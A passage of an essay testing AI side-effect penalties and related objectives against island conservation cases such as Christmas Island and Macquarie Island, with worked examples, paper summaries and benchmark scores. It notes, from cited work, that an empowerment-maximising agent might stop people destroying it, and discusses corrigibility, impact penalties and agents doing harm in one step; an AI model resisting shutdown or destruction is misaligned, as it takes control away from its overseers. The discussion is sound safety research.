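Weights on states work much better. Suppose the designer gives no weight to the two rewards for having rats and a grazed shore, and averages the other two. The penalty falls to 0.06 for the eradication and is 0.44 for the spill. Any $\beta$ between about 2.3 and 17 then allows the eradication and prevents the spill, even if both earn a reward of 1. If the penalty also counts only decreases, it is zero for the eradication.

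| Event | All changes | Decreases only | All changes, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradication, shore unaffected | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Eradication, shore recovers | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Fuel spill, rats stay | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The designer has to know which shore is healthy to choose those weights. On Hawadax that knowledge came from years of fieldwork on other islands. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, but people comparing photographs of the shore might well prefer the one with more mussels and sea stars. On the coast of British Columbia, people who harvest shellfish and people who want more kelp could give opposite weights to the same states, even if both groups understood the ecology.

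A weight of zero can also remove protection from a native species that has come to depend on an invader. On Macquarie Island, for example, brown skuas came to depend on rabbits for food. A designer who gave zero weight to every state with rabbits would also have discarded the states in which skuas had enough to eat, unless skuas had another source of food in some of the states without rabbits.

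## Which harms would escape the penalties even if the agent foresaw them?

On Hawadax, the AUP penalty was high for a change that managers wanted. RR and AUP can also be close to zero for changes that almost nobody wants, even when the agent's model includes every species and predicts every consequence correctly. Both penalties measure what the agent could still do, and many harms don't change that. This can happen in at least six ways. As before, the ecological figures are hand-worked examples with the stepwise inaction baseline, not experimental results.

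### Harm that heals

As in the toy model of Macquarie Island, the undiscounted RR penalty does not depend on how long a recovery takes. On Little Barrier Island, Cook's petrels bred poorly for more than two decades after managers removed the cats, then recovered once the rats were gone. If an agent had known it could eventually eradicate the rats, those poor breeding seasons would have added nothing to its penalty.

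Discounting reachability is the usual way to make a penalty count temporary harm, but inaction rollouts weaken its effect. Suppose an action makes a fish stock crash, and the stock takes 20 years to recover by itself. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the reachability of a full stock falls from 1 to 0.82, a loss of 0.18. In an inaction rollout, however, the loss shrinks each year as the stock recovers, and it is zero after 20 years. If the rollout also uses 0.99, the weighted average loss is only 0.019. An AUP reward given for every year with a full stock produces the same two figures. The rollouts help both penalties detect delayed harm, but in this example they make temporary harm look about ten times smaller.

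A steeper discount of 0.9 raises the average loss to 0.64, but a harm that begins 20 years from now then counts only 12% as much as an immediate one. A designer could instead use the largest loss in any single year of the rollout. The crash would then count for 0.18 at a discount of 0.99, and delayed harm would count in full. But forecasts for distant years, which are the least reliable, would matter as much as forecasts for next year.

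Discounted reachability accounts for how long recovery takes, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it ignores any reward the agent would have to give up on the way back to a state. They suggest adding a term for this. Restoring Macquarie Island's vegetation took a great deal of money and labour, but discounted RR would count only the years it took.

### Whose options do the penalties protect?

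Suppose an agent depletes a reef of abalone. It has a hatchery and could restock the reef in two years, while local divers have no hatchery and would have to wait 50 years for the reef to recover. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the loss of a healthy reef is 0.02 if the designer measures what the agent can do, and 0.39 if the designer measures what the divers can do. RR and AUP would give the lower figure. The agent gets this lower penalty for being able to restock the reef, even if it never does, so a more capable agent gets a lower penalty for the same damage.

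An agent's legal powers can also let a harm escape the penalty. In British Columbia, an agent with a permit to move sea otters could reverse their spread onto shellfish grounds, so it would incur little penalty for the spread, even though the Indigenous communities that harvest those shellfish have no legal power to move the otters.

### What should "impact" mean?

Researchers who worked on the two penalties have debated a closely related question on an online forum. Turner argued that people consider an event important when it changes their ability to get what they want, so impact happens to people, not to the state of the world. In one of Turner's examples, a distant part of the universe that nobody can ever visit rotates by 180 degrees. This is an enormous impact if measured by reachable states, because states with the old orientation can no longer be reached, but it is no impact if measured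 by what anyone can attain.

Krakovna worried that any measure applied to the real world would mostly pick up things people don't care about, such as the positions of air molecules. Random auxiliary rewards might make this worse, since most would reward particular arrangements of molecules. Turner replied that the version of AUP intended for the real world doesn't score states in this way. Another participant objected that if AUP is not about effects on the world, "impact measure" is the wrong name.

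In Turner's theory, an action has an impact on people if it changes how well they can achieve what they really want. The AUP method can't use that definition directly because the designer doesn't know what people really want, so it measures how well the agent could pursue a set of substitute goals. Much of Turner's argument supports the theory without showing that the method follows it, and for the abalone reef only the theory gives a sensible answer.

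But the theory also has a weakness when applied to ecosystems. If a beetle species that nobody will ever see or study dies out, people can still attain nearly everything they could before, so the extinction has an impact only if somebody wants the beetle to exist. A measure based on states counts the loss regardless, provided the model includes the beetle. Anyone who thinks species matter apart from what people want from them therefore has a reason to keep some measure of change in the world, even if it also counts many trivial changes.

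### Measures that track other people's options

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's own prospects with those of others. In the basic version, the agent earns its ordinary reward $r_1$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha_1$, until it finishes in some state $s'$. It then receives an extra

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a function that measures how valuable the final state is to somebody else, $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right one, and $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient". Without discounting, the simplest future-task reward is a special case in which every $V$ belongs to the agent itself.

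A second version counts other agents' rewards at every step, which suits wildlife management better because the job never finishes. Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where two agents each have to build a box and there is only one key to the factory:

| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
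| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With a very low coefficient, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning it loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. Above 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first, which doesn't improve the total. The useful range is therefore much wider than in the toy model of Macquarie Island, but mainly because the first agent loses so little by returning the key.

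If the designer includes the divers' value functions, a depleted reef counts as a loss even though the agent owns a hatchery. The designer still has to decide how to combine people's values. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses where to leave a toy for several others. If it maximises the average value, it leaves the toy near most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it minimises the distance to whoever is farthest away. If it counts only losses from the starting state, it doesn't move the toy, because moving it would make one of them worse off. An agent choosing where to put a marine reserve could likewise pick a different place under each rule.

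Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest giving more weight to groups that are worse off. They also describe a version that counts the activities other people could still begin. Unless the designer also multiplied by the harvest's value, this version would count a clam harvest as intact as long as people could start one, even if they gathered very few clams.

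The 2021 paper doesn't explain how to obtain realistic value functions, and it acknowledges that different people's values may be on very different scales. In the basic version, an agent that expects a bad final score may also have a reason never to finish.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid guessing what people want by considering a wide range of goals they might have. For each goal, they estimate the discounted probability that a person would achieve it, given how people actually behave. Someone who can be certain of achieving any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. They combine the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ as

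$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose two people each have four goals within certain reach, so each has 2 bits. An action then leaves one of them with only two goals, or 1 bit. With $\xi$ at 1, no gain to the other person, however large, can make up for this loss. An agent that used this formula would not trade one village's shellfish for a richer fishery elsewhere if the village had so little else to fall back on.

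This is an objective to maximise, not a penalty on change. The estimates include the agent's help, so if the agent reliably restocks the reef whenever the divers ask, the divers' estimated power doesn't fall, even though they would lose that power if the agent broke down. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume a small chance that it will start acting randomly, or even against people's interests. They also expect the agent to let people pause it in most cases but to stop them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. To prevent this kind of resistance, Turner and colleagues penalised gains in the agent's abilities.

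*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the measure, which assumes that people plan for the worst action the agent hasn't ruled out. This gives the agent a reason to make binding promises that people can plan around, such as a promise to restock the reef.

People can also lose influence while every state remains reachable. If an agent delivered the same quantity of abalone every year whatever the divers did, abalone would still be available, but the divers would have no influence over the supply. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure such losses by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. In simulations on a 5×5 grid, an assistant trained to help one user reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its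 abilities and training objective. The figure was highest for an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander.

Those rates depend on the baseline, which was an assistant acting at random. In some layouts, the bystander starts trapped behind a box and the trained assistant leaves the box there. This counts as a loss because a random assistant might have moved the box, but it would not count as one if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for both people's influence. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

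These methods can penalize otherwise overlooked harms to people whom the designer has included. Someone still has to decide whether to include the divers, their grandchildren or the otters, and none of the experiments involved an ecosystem.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Krakovna and colleagues exclude the bad results of inaction from the penalty because the agent doesn't cause them. However, an agent can make such a result happen sooner, and the penalty for doing so may be small.

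Suppose cats will wipe out a petrel colony in ten years, and the agent destroys the colony today by building a hut on the site. With undiscounted reachability and a rollout discount of 0.99 per year, the forecasts with and without the hut differ only in the first ten years, which make up 9.6% of the total weight. The agent's penalty is therefore less than a tenth of what it would be for destroying a safe colony. If the colony had only one year left, the penalty would be 1% of that amount.

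The agent did cause the loss of those ten years, and people might have saved the colony in that time, as managers probably saved the black petrels on Little Barrier Island. The best fix is to include what other people might do in the forecast. With a 50% chance of rescue, the penalty for building the hut rises from 9.6% to 55% of the full amount. Basing the penalty on the largest loss in any single year would give the full amount, because the colony is alive in the baseline today.

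### A rare species among many

RR gives every state the same weight, so the importance of a species depends on how many levels the designer uses to record it. Suppose a model records a rare parrot as present or absent and a common finch at ten levels, from 0 to 9. If the parrot dies out for good, half of all states become unreachable and undiscounted RR is 0.5. RR is also 0.5 if the finches can never again rise above level 4, and it is 0.9 if they die out for good. Rare species are often hard to count, so they often get less protection than species that people monitor closely.

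AUP can give a rare species even less weight. With one auxiliary reward for each of 200 species, the parrot's extinction changes the average by 0.005. An action that shifts the agent's prospects on every reward by 1% changes it by 0.01, twice as much.

The obvious fix is to weight the rewards unequally. If the parrot's reward has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, its extinction counts for 0.33, while the 1% shift still counts for 0.01. A designer could take the weights from an official list of threatened species, which would be less arbitrary than asking people to compare photographs. But such a list doesn't necessarily include the species an ecosystem depends on most, and it offers no ranking for species that nobody has assessed.

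Measuring human options instead doesn't solve this problem. Heitzig and Potham treat all possible goals equally when they calculate a person's power. They suggest that a later version could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, which might reduce the protection for a parrot few people have heard of.

### Many small harvests

It seems plausible that an agent could escape a penalty by doing damage in small steps, since the stepwise baseline resets each time. The arithmetic mostly shows the opposite. Suppose a reef has 100 abalone that don't breed during the harvest, the agent can't restock them, and an auxiliary reward pays in proportion to the number left. The agent takes 80, either all at once or in eight harvests of 10:

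| Version of AUP | One harvest of 80 | Eight harvests of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value, without SCALE | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Divided by SCALE, abalone reward only | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| Divided by SCALE, with nine equal rewards that the harvest doesn't affect | 0.080 | 0.083 |

In the formula from Turner and colleagues, SCALE shrinks as the reef empties, just as it does with each extinction, so each harvest of 10 is a larger share of what remains than the last. Small harvests therefore bring a higher total penalty than one large harvest, especially when few of the auxiliary rewards concern anything besides the reef.

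SCALE could also rise, which would reduce the penalties for later harvests, but it can't rise quickly. In a world without chance events, the agent could get the same gains by harvesting later, so each harvest now saves it only a little waiting. With the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, eight harvests could raise SCALE by only a few percent.

Taking small steps doesn't reduce the RR penalty either, as long as nothing else changes between them, because RR counts each step's losses and ignores the gains. In the kelp model with hysteresis, lowering the otters from level 3 to level 0 one level at a time gives a total penalty of 0.17, while a single action that did the same would give 0.12.

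The agent may therefore prefer to do all its damage at once. This incentive is worrying in wildlife management, where a series of small harvests would give people time to notice a decline and stop it.

Harm done in small steps escapes the penalty if the designer ignores changes below some threshold, perhaps to avoid penalising the agent for noise in the counts. With a threshold of 5% per step, thirty harvests that each took 4% of the remaining abalone would remove 71% of the population without any penalty. Applying the threshold to the agent's total effect since it started would fix this, but the designer would need a long forecast of the reef without the agent.

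### Animals that suffer and die

Removing a predator can cause a boom and crash like those that Haller-Bull and Bode simulated. Suppose 1,000 wallabies become 5,000, then 4,500 starve, and the population eventually returns to 1,000. If the agent can still reach every earlier state, the undiscounted relative reachability (RR) penalty is zero. Adding the animals' hunger to the model doesn't raise the penalty, because the agent can return to a state in which no wallaby is hungry.

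An AUP reward for well-fed wallabies measures how well the agent could keep them fed if it tried. If the agent has enough fodder, that value hardly changes during the famine, whether or not it feeds them. The way animals die may also make no difference to the penalty, because an island cleared of rabbits by myxomatosis, which blinds them, can end up in the same state as one cleared by shooting.

One possible fix is to give the agent some concern for individuals. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a penalty similar to AUP with a reward for empathy, which the agent learns by imagining itself in another's position. In one gridworld, the agent can free a trapped person only by smashing a vat. It rescued the person in 0.3% of episodes with the side-effect penalty alone and in 99.8% with the empathy reward added. The agent could learn what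 being trapped was like by entering a vat itself, but it has no comparable way to learn about starvation.

Alamdari and colleagues intend their "others" to include natural processes such as waterways, so a designer could presumably add animals. The version that counts rewards at every step could subtract 1 point for each day that a wallaby starves, or 135,000 points if 4,500 wallabies starve for 30 days each. But an island with no wallabies would lose no points, so the agent would have a reason to prevent them from breeding, or to kill them quickly. Rewarding good days as well would avoid this, but might encourage the agent to breed as many wallabies as the food could support. Heitzig and Potham expect similar questions about population size to arise for their measure of human power.

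*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method that first rules out actions that would do unacceptable harm to those in the agent's care, then lets the agent pursue its own objective using only the remaining actions. If the designer extended that care to every animal, since cats and rabbits can suffer just as petrels can, and treated any killing as unacceptable, the rule would have prevented all the eradications on Macquarie Island.

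## What if the agent's model leaves out the species that matters?

RR and AUP compare one forecast with another, so they can't count a harm that the agent's model fails to predict. The calculations so far assumed a correct model, which real managers rarely have. On Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, managers had little data and faced a possible cascade. Feral cats and black rats, which have lived there for more than a century, both prey on the red-tailed tropicbird, a seabird that nests on the ground. Cats eat the chicks and adults, and rats eat the eggs and chicks. But cats also eat rats, so removing the cats could increase the number of rats. A programme to eradicate the cats began in 2010. In *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*, Plein, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) calculated how many extra rats would make such a programme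 backfire.

### Why the penalty can be zero

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the island has 2,800 tropicbirds and would keep them if the cats stayed. Once the cats are gone, rats multiply, and only half the birds are left from the tenth year onwards. For simplicity, the penalty here is the share of the colony lost, averaged over an inaction rollout with a discount of 0.99 per year, and it ignores the birds the cats would have eaten.

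| Agent's model | Forecast loss of tropicbirds | Penalty for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Half the colony from year 10 | 0.45 |
| No rats | None | 0 |
| Correct, but the rollout stops after five years | None | 0 |
| Includes rats, but assumes they don't eat eggs or chicks | None | 0 |

A model that includes cats and tropicbirds but not rats would normally predict that the birds increase when the cats are removed, so a version of AUP that penalises gains might even penalise the agent for a recovery that never happens. Likewise, if the designer leaves the vegetation out of the toy model of Macquarie Island, RR for removing the cats is 0.5 in both the benign and cascade worlds.

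A rollout that is too short can also make a harm look like a benefit. In Haller‐Bull and Bode's simulations, it might include the herbivore's boom after predator control but miss the crash. In one simulated community, the herbivore never fell below its original number as long as the control intensity stayed under 0.38. Stronger control produced a faster early rise and then a deeper crash. An agent that looked only at the rise would conclude that the strongest control was best.

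In the last row of the table, the model gets a link between species wrong. Its forecast includes the surge in rats, which adds to the AUP penalty if one of the designer's auxiliary rewards depends on rats. The agent may then leave the cats alone, but not because of any effect on tropicbirds. With a different set of auxiliary rewards, the penalty would give it no reason to leave them alone.

### How noise differs from a missing species

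Even with the right model, an agent can fail to distinguish its effect from natural fluctuation. *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations* (Bray and Wang, 2020) describes ecosystems in which a species' numbers vary by orders of magnitude without a regular cycle.

Suppose the number of tropicbirds varies with a standard deviation of 300, and removing the cats lowers the average by 100. Comparing one simulated run with the cats to one without could easily suggest an increase. With 1,800 runs of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard error of only 10, and if the agent uses the same simulated weather in both sets, it needs far fewer runs. More runs therefore reduce the error from noise, but if the model has no rats, they only give a more precise estimate of zero effect on the tropicbirds.

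Noise makes the other errors harder to correct, though. A simulator can produce thousands of years of data overnight, but the island supplies only one count a year, so an agent may need decades of data to learn that a link exists. Bray and Wang also note that historical data are a poor guide to conditions nobody has observed. Their method does better by using regularities in how populations fluctuate, and it predicted extreme events outside the historical range in several ecosystems, including marine plankton and a deciduous forest.

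### How predictable are cascades?

Doak, Estes and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics*, define an ecological surprise as a substantial, unanticipated change in the abundance of one or more species caused by a previously unsuspected process. Most of the established field ecologists they surveyed had encountered at least one. Because a career includes many observations, the survey doesn't show how likely a surprise is after any particular intervention. But an unsuspected process is by definition missing from everyone's model, and they conclude that better analysis can't easily remove this uncertainty.

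Models also do badly when no species is missing. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* tested them on 110 laboratory ecosystems, each with three to five species of single-celled animals that researchers counted daily for 19 days. The standard model gives each species $i$ a growth rate that depends on the abundance $n_j$ of every species:

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\frac{dn_i}{dt} = r_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,n_j$$

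Here $r_i$ is species $i$'s own growth rate and $a_{ij}$ is the effect of species $j$ on species $i$. An agent that believes a link is absent sets $a_{ij}$ to zero. Including starting numbers, a model of three species has 15 parameters and a model of five has 35. The researchers found 500 sets of parameters for each ecosystem that fitted the counts about equally well.

Given data from the first 18 days, none of the 50 best-fitting models for any ecosystem predicted every species on day 19 to within 25%. Forecasting no change did about as well. The researchers also simulated suppressing one species, and counted a prediction as clear if at least 85% of the models agreed on whether another species would rise or fall. In 91% of cases, the prediction was unclear. The models agreed on the type of relationship between two species, such as competition or predation, in fewer than 1% of cases.

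This is a problem for an inaction rollout, which depends on such a prediction. The test used only one family of models and short records, so other methods might do better. But the animals lived in closed vessels under constant conditions, and the counts were more complete than most managers get.

When many models fit, ecologists often keep them all and look at the spread of their predictions, a practice called *ensemble ecosystem modelling*. *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* (2023) describes a method that cuts the time needed for large food webs from months to hours. Ecologists can then include more species, which reduces the risk of leaving out an important one, but the method can't identify which of the models that fit is right.

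Haller-Bull and Bode got more encouraging results when they trained a statistical tool to predict how far a herbivore would crash after predator control. Given only five inputs, each with an error of up to 10%, it correctly identified 97% of the worst crashes. It also put 30% of the communities with little or no crash in the worst category, partly because the researchers had tuned it to avoid missing severe cases. However, the same type of model generated the communities used for training and testing. In the laboratory study, Bode and coauthors warn that such tests can overstate accuracy because they assume the model's structure is right.

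*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* defines the *forecast horizon* as the point in time, space or conditions beyond which forecasts are too poor to be useful. For example, researchers have predicted the peak of influenza outbreaks up to seven weeks ahead, even though the disease's dynamics are chaotic. An agent's model can simulate centuries, but results from beyond the horizon change the side-effect penalty without making it more informative.

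*Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts*, by Limberger, Daugaard and colleagues, suggests that low diversity may make an ecosystem less predictable when conditions change, because there are fewer species to buffer the rise or fall of a whole group. Islands with few species may therefore not be easier to predict.

### Thresholds for Christmas Island

Plein and colleagues avoided forecasting the rats at all. They asked how many cats and rats the tropicbirds could withstand, and left it to managers to find out whether the rats were approaching that number. Their measure of the colony's prospects is the *reproduction ratio*:

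$$\eta = \frac{N_{J,3}}{N_{A,0}-N_{A,1}}$$

The numerator is the number of this season's chicks that will survive to breed at age three. The denominator is the number of adults that die during the season. If $\eta$ is below 1, the colony shrinks.

Nobody had measured how many birds a cat or rat eats on the island, so the team worked it out from energy:

$$\text{prey eaten per day} = \frac{\text{daily energy need} \times \text{share of diet}}{\text{mass of prey} \times \text{energy per gram}}$$

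A typical rat there weighs 132 g and needs about 177 kilojoules a day. A tropicbird egg contains about 1,920 kilojoules. If eggs make up 4% of the rat's diet, it eats one about every 270 days. Over the 42 days of incubation, that comes to one egg for every six or seven rats.

The team took its diet figures from distant places, using droppings from the Galápagos for cats and stomach contents from New Zealand for the share of chicks in the rats' diet. It had no figure for eggs, so it assumed that rats ate twice as large a share of eggs as of chicks. It then repeated the calculation with randomly varied inputs to see how uncertain the answer was.

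| Threshold | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rats that would stop the colony growing, with no cats | 1,607 | 103 to 5,910 |
| Cats that would do the same, with no rats | 21 | 2 to 82 |
| Extra rats that cancel the benefit of removing one cat | 77 | 30 to 174 |

Suppose the island had 15 cats and 300 rats. By the central estimates, removing all the cats would leave the tropicbirds worse off if the rats rose above 1,455 (300 plus 77 for each cat). The colony would decline if the rats rose above 1,607. A cautious manager could use 30 rats per cat instead of 77 and start controlling rats at 750.

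The figure of 77 is more reliable than 1,607 because it doesn't depend on the size of the colony. The team used an old estimate of 2,800 birds, and the current number is unknown. If the colony is half that size, the first two thresholds halve and the third stays the same. But all the figures for rats depend on the borrowed diets. If rats ate twice as many eggs and chicks as assumed, the limit of 1,607 would fall to about 800 and the limit of 77 to about 39.

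This model couldn't supply the rollout for RR or AUP because it doesn't predict how rats respond to the loss of cats. A designer could still use it as a rule for when the agent must stop and control the rats. The rule works only because people already suspected the rats were a threat. Plein and colleagues left out the island's other species, storms, and food shortages at sea. They argue that adding more to a model can make its answers less certain without making them more accurate.

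### Can current AI agents work out a food web?

A capable agent might discover the links missing from its model. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested something close to this with 20 text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, Ecosphere, the player stocks a sealed habitat from a list of plants, microbes and animals, then watches a 30-day simulation. Only surviving animals earn points.

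The hidden rules include a small cascade. Shrimp and snails both eat moss, and the shrimp get to it first, so the snails starve. A newt eats both, but a single newt thins out the shrimp enough for the snails to survive. Animals also produce waste that turns into toxic gas unless the player has stocked enough microbes. A player who looks after only the animals that earn points can therefore lose those animals.

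Each player had five attempts at the same habitat. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result, and the agents' scores are averages over three trials. Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that let a language model use tools and files.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 85.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 80.1 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 79.9 | 57.8 |
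| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between attempts | 75.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 69.4 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 46.1 | 25.0 |

The human figure is for the best of at least 21 students, so it doesn't show that people in general are better at this. Across all 20 games, the average participant's best score was 43.6, compared with 81.8 for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

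It is also unclear how much the agents learned from the game. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.1 even with no memory of earlier attempts, which suggests that general knowledge of ecosystems and a few lucky tries can account for much of a score. However, Li and colleagues found evidence in the game records that all 11 agents they checked had worked out the feeding rules in at least one trial, though only two had found the best possible stocking plan.

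Ecosphere is much easier than a real island because the player gets a complete list of species and only has to work out how they interact. The simulation also has no chance events, and after a collapse the player starts again with the same habitat. The gap between the agents' best and average scores shows how much they relied on those restarts. On Christmas Island, nobody can start over after a collapse, and the species that causes the trouble may not be on anyone's list.

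### Averaging over the agent's beliefs

If an agent can't be sure of its model, it can spread its belief over several. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP in this way, as one part of a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The penalty is

$$\text{BeliefAUP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\Big|$$

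Each $u^{(i)}$ is one of $k$ auxiliary goals, scored from 0 to 1. The belief $b$ gives the probability of each possible state before the action, and $b'$ gives the agent's predicted probabilities for the state afterwards. The penalty is the change in the expected score, averaged over the goals.

Suppose the only goal is a large tropicbird colony, the colony now scores 0.5, and one step is long enough for the birds to respond. The table, worked out by hand, compares Nayebi's penalty with two alternatives. The first alternative averages the size of the change over the models, ignoring its direction, and the second measures how much the models disagree.

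| Agent's beliefs about removing the cats | Belief-based AUP | Average size of change | Disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance the birds die out, otherwise no change | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Equal chances of a rise to 0.7 and a fall to 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No model contains rats, and all predict no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, averaging over beliefs helps, because an agent that used only its most likely model would expect no change and get no penalty. In the second row, the possible rise and fall cancel out, because the formula averages the scores before taking the difference. The laboratory ecosystems suggest such cancellation could happen often, since models that fit the same data frequently disagree about the direction of an effect. Averaging the size of the change instead avoids the problem.

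The formula also penalizes the agent for natural changes in an ecosystem. Nayebi defines the no-op as leaving the world exactly as it is, so a bad breeding season counts as an impact even if the agent only waited. This baseline is like the starting-state baseline, except that it resets at every step.

Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure stays below a limit that rises with the error in the agent's learned objectives. The proof assumes a known bound on that error. If the true penalty for removing the cats is large and the agent estimates zero because its model has no rats, the error is large, and the agent can't detect it from its model. The design's requirement that the agent put deference to people ahead of low impact may be more useful here. The agent waits for approval before it acts, so someone who knows about the rats could refuse.

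### More caution when the agent is unsure

A designer could also add the disagreement between models to the penalty, so that the agent becomes more careful as its uncertainty grows. Nayebi mentions a related idea, widening the gaps between the safety goals and the task when uncertainty rises, but only as future work. Penalizing disagreement would stop the possible rise and fall in the second row of the table from cancelling out. It does nothing in the third row. Models that all leave out the rats can agree perfectly, however many there are, so the agent is least careful when its models share the same mistake.

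The agent could instead reserve some probability for harms that none of its models contain. If it reserves 5% for a loss of 1, every unfamiliar action gets an extra penalty of 0.05. But mending a fence in a new place gets the same extra penalty as removing every cat, unless the designer scales the penalty by something visible, such as how many animals the action removes or whether it can be reversed. The 5% would also be a guess. If it is too high, the agent leaves the cats in place and they keep eating tropicbirds.

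Acting in stages gives the agent a chance to discover its mistake. It could remove a tenth of the cats, compare the result with its forecast, and stop if more nests fail than predicted. Doak and colleagues recommend this kind of adaptive management, but it works only if the agent measures the right thing early enough. Young tropicbirds stay at sea until they are about three, so failed nests wouldn't reduce the number of breeding adults for several years. Counting nests or rats would give an earlier warning, but an agent with no rats in its model has no reason to count them.

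The agent also needs a reason to respond to the warning, and the stepwise baseline doesn't give it one. The inaction baseline would penalise the agent for the gap between the colony it observes and the larger one it had predicted there would be if it did nothing. That would give it a reason to find out what was eating the eggs, although it would incur the same penalty if a cyclone had destroyed the nests.

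## Is it better to put the other species into the objective?

If a designer knows that tropicbirds matter, they can add a point to the agent's reward for every breeding pair, without relying on a general penalty. This works for any harm that someone has thought of, and it doesn't require choosing a baseline. But as with the seabird count, the agent may harm whatever the reward leaves out.

### What happens to whatever the list leaves out

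*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this worry as a theorem. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. A state $s$ is possible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. In effect, the attributes draw on a limited resource, so lowering one makes room to raise another.

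They proved that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could score better by lowering it a little and raising an attribute that is in the objective, so it would not have settled.

Suppose four species start with a score of 5 each, for a total of 20, and the squares of their scores can add up to at most 100. An agent whose objective counts only two species raises those to 7.1 each and drives the other two to zero, so the total falls to 14.1. If the designer adds a third species to the objective, the total rises to 17.3, which is still below 20, and the fourth species dies out.

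Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that, for every $u$, the set of possible states that give people a utility of at least $u$ is compact, which roughly means that moving the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level. If the set is not compact for some $u$, at least one incomplete objective avoids this result.

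### Which of these assumptions hold in an ecosystem?

The assumption of competition for a limited resource suits land, money and sometimes food, but it suits food webs less well. Where sea otters eat the urchins that graze on kelp, for example, more otters can mean more kelp. An agent whose objective included only otters might therefore help the kelp too.

The model also assumes that more of every attribute is always better. This is false for rabbits on Macquarie Island, although a designer could count the absence of rabbits instead. And a population can't fall below zero, so the loss is unlimited only in the sense that people might regard an extinction as worse than any gain.

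Finally, the agent has to keep maximizing its objective. Many conservation targets have an end point. The managers of Macquarie Island wanted no cats, and an agent with that target could stop after removing the last one. Yet the rabbits still stripped the slopes, and this didn't help the petrels return. The theorem describes an agent that takes from one species to benefit another. In a cascade, the loss may benefit no species on the list, so a target with an end point doesn't prevent it.

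In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude more broadly that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe with virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. One of the conditions is that simple or random behaviour is safe, which is doubtful on islands like Macquarie, where rats and mice arrived by accident.

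### Sea otters and abalone

*Managing Interacting Species* (Chadès, Martin and colleagues, 2007) is the closest existing experiment to naming both species in the objective. It used reinforcement learning to plan the recovery of sea otters and northern abalone. Canada had listed both species as at risk, and managers were planning for each separately.

The state combined 20 levels of abalone density with 10 levels of otter numbers. The agent could do nothing, reintroduce 93 otters (only once), enforce the ban on poaching, remove some otters, or combine removal with enforcement. It made a decision every five years for 50 years and learned from 500,000 simulated runs. Poachers took most of the largest abalone each year unless the agent enforced the ban, and an oil spill killed 20–40% of the otters about once a decade.

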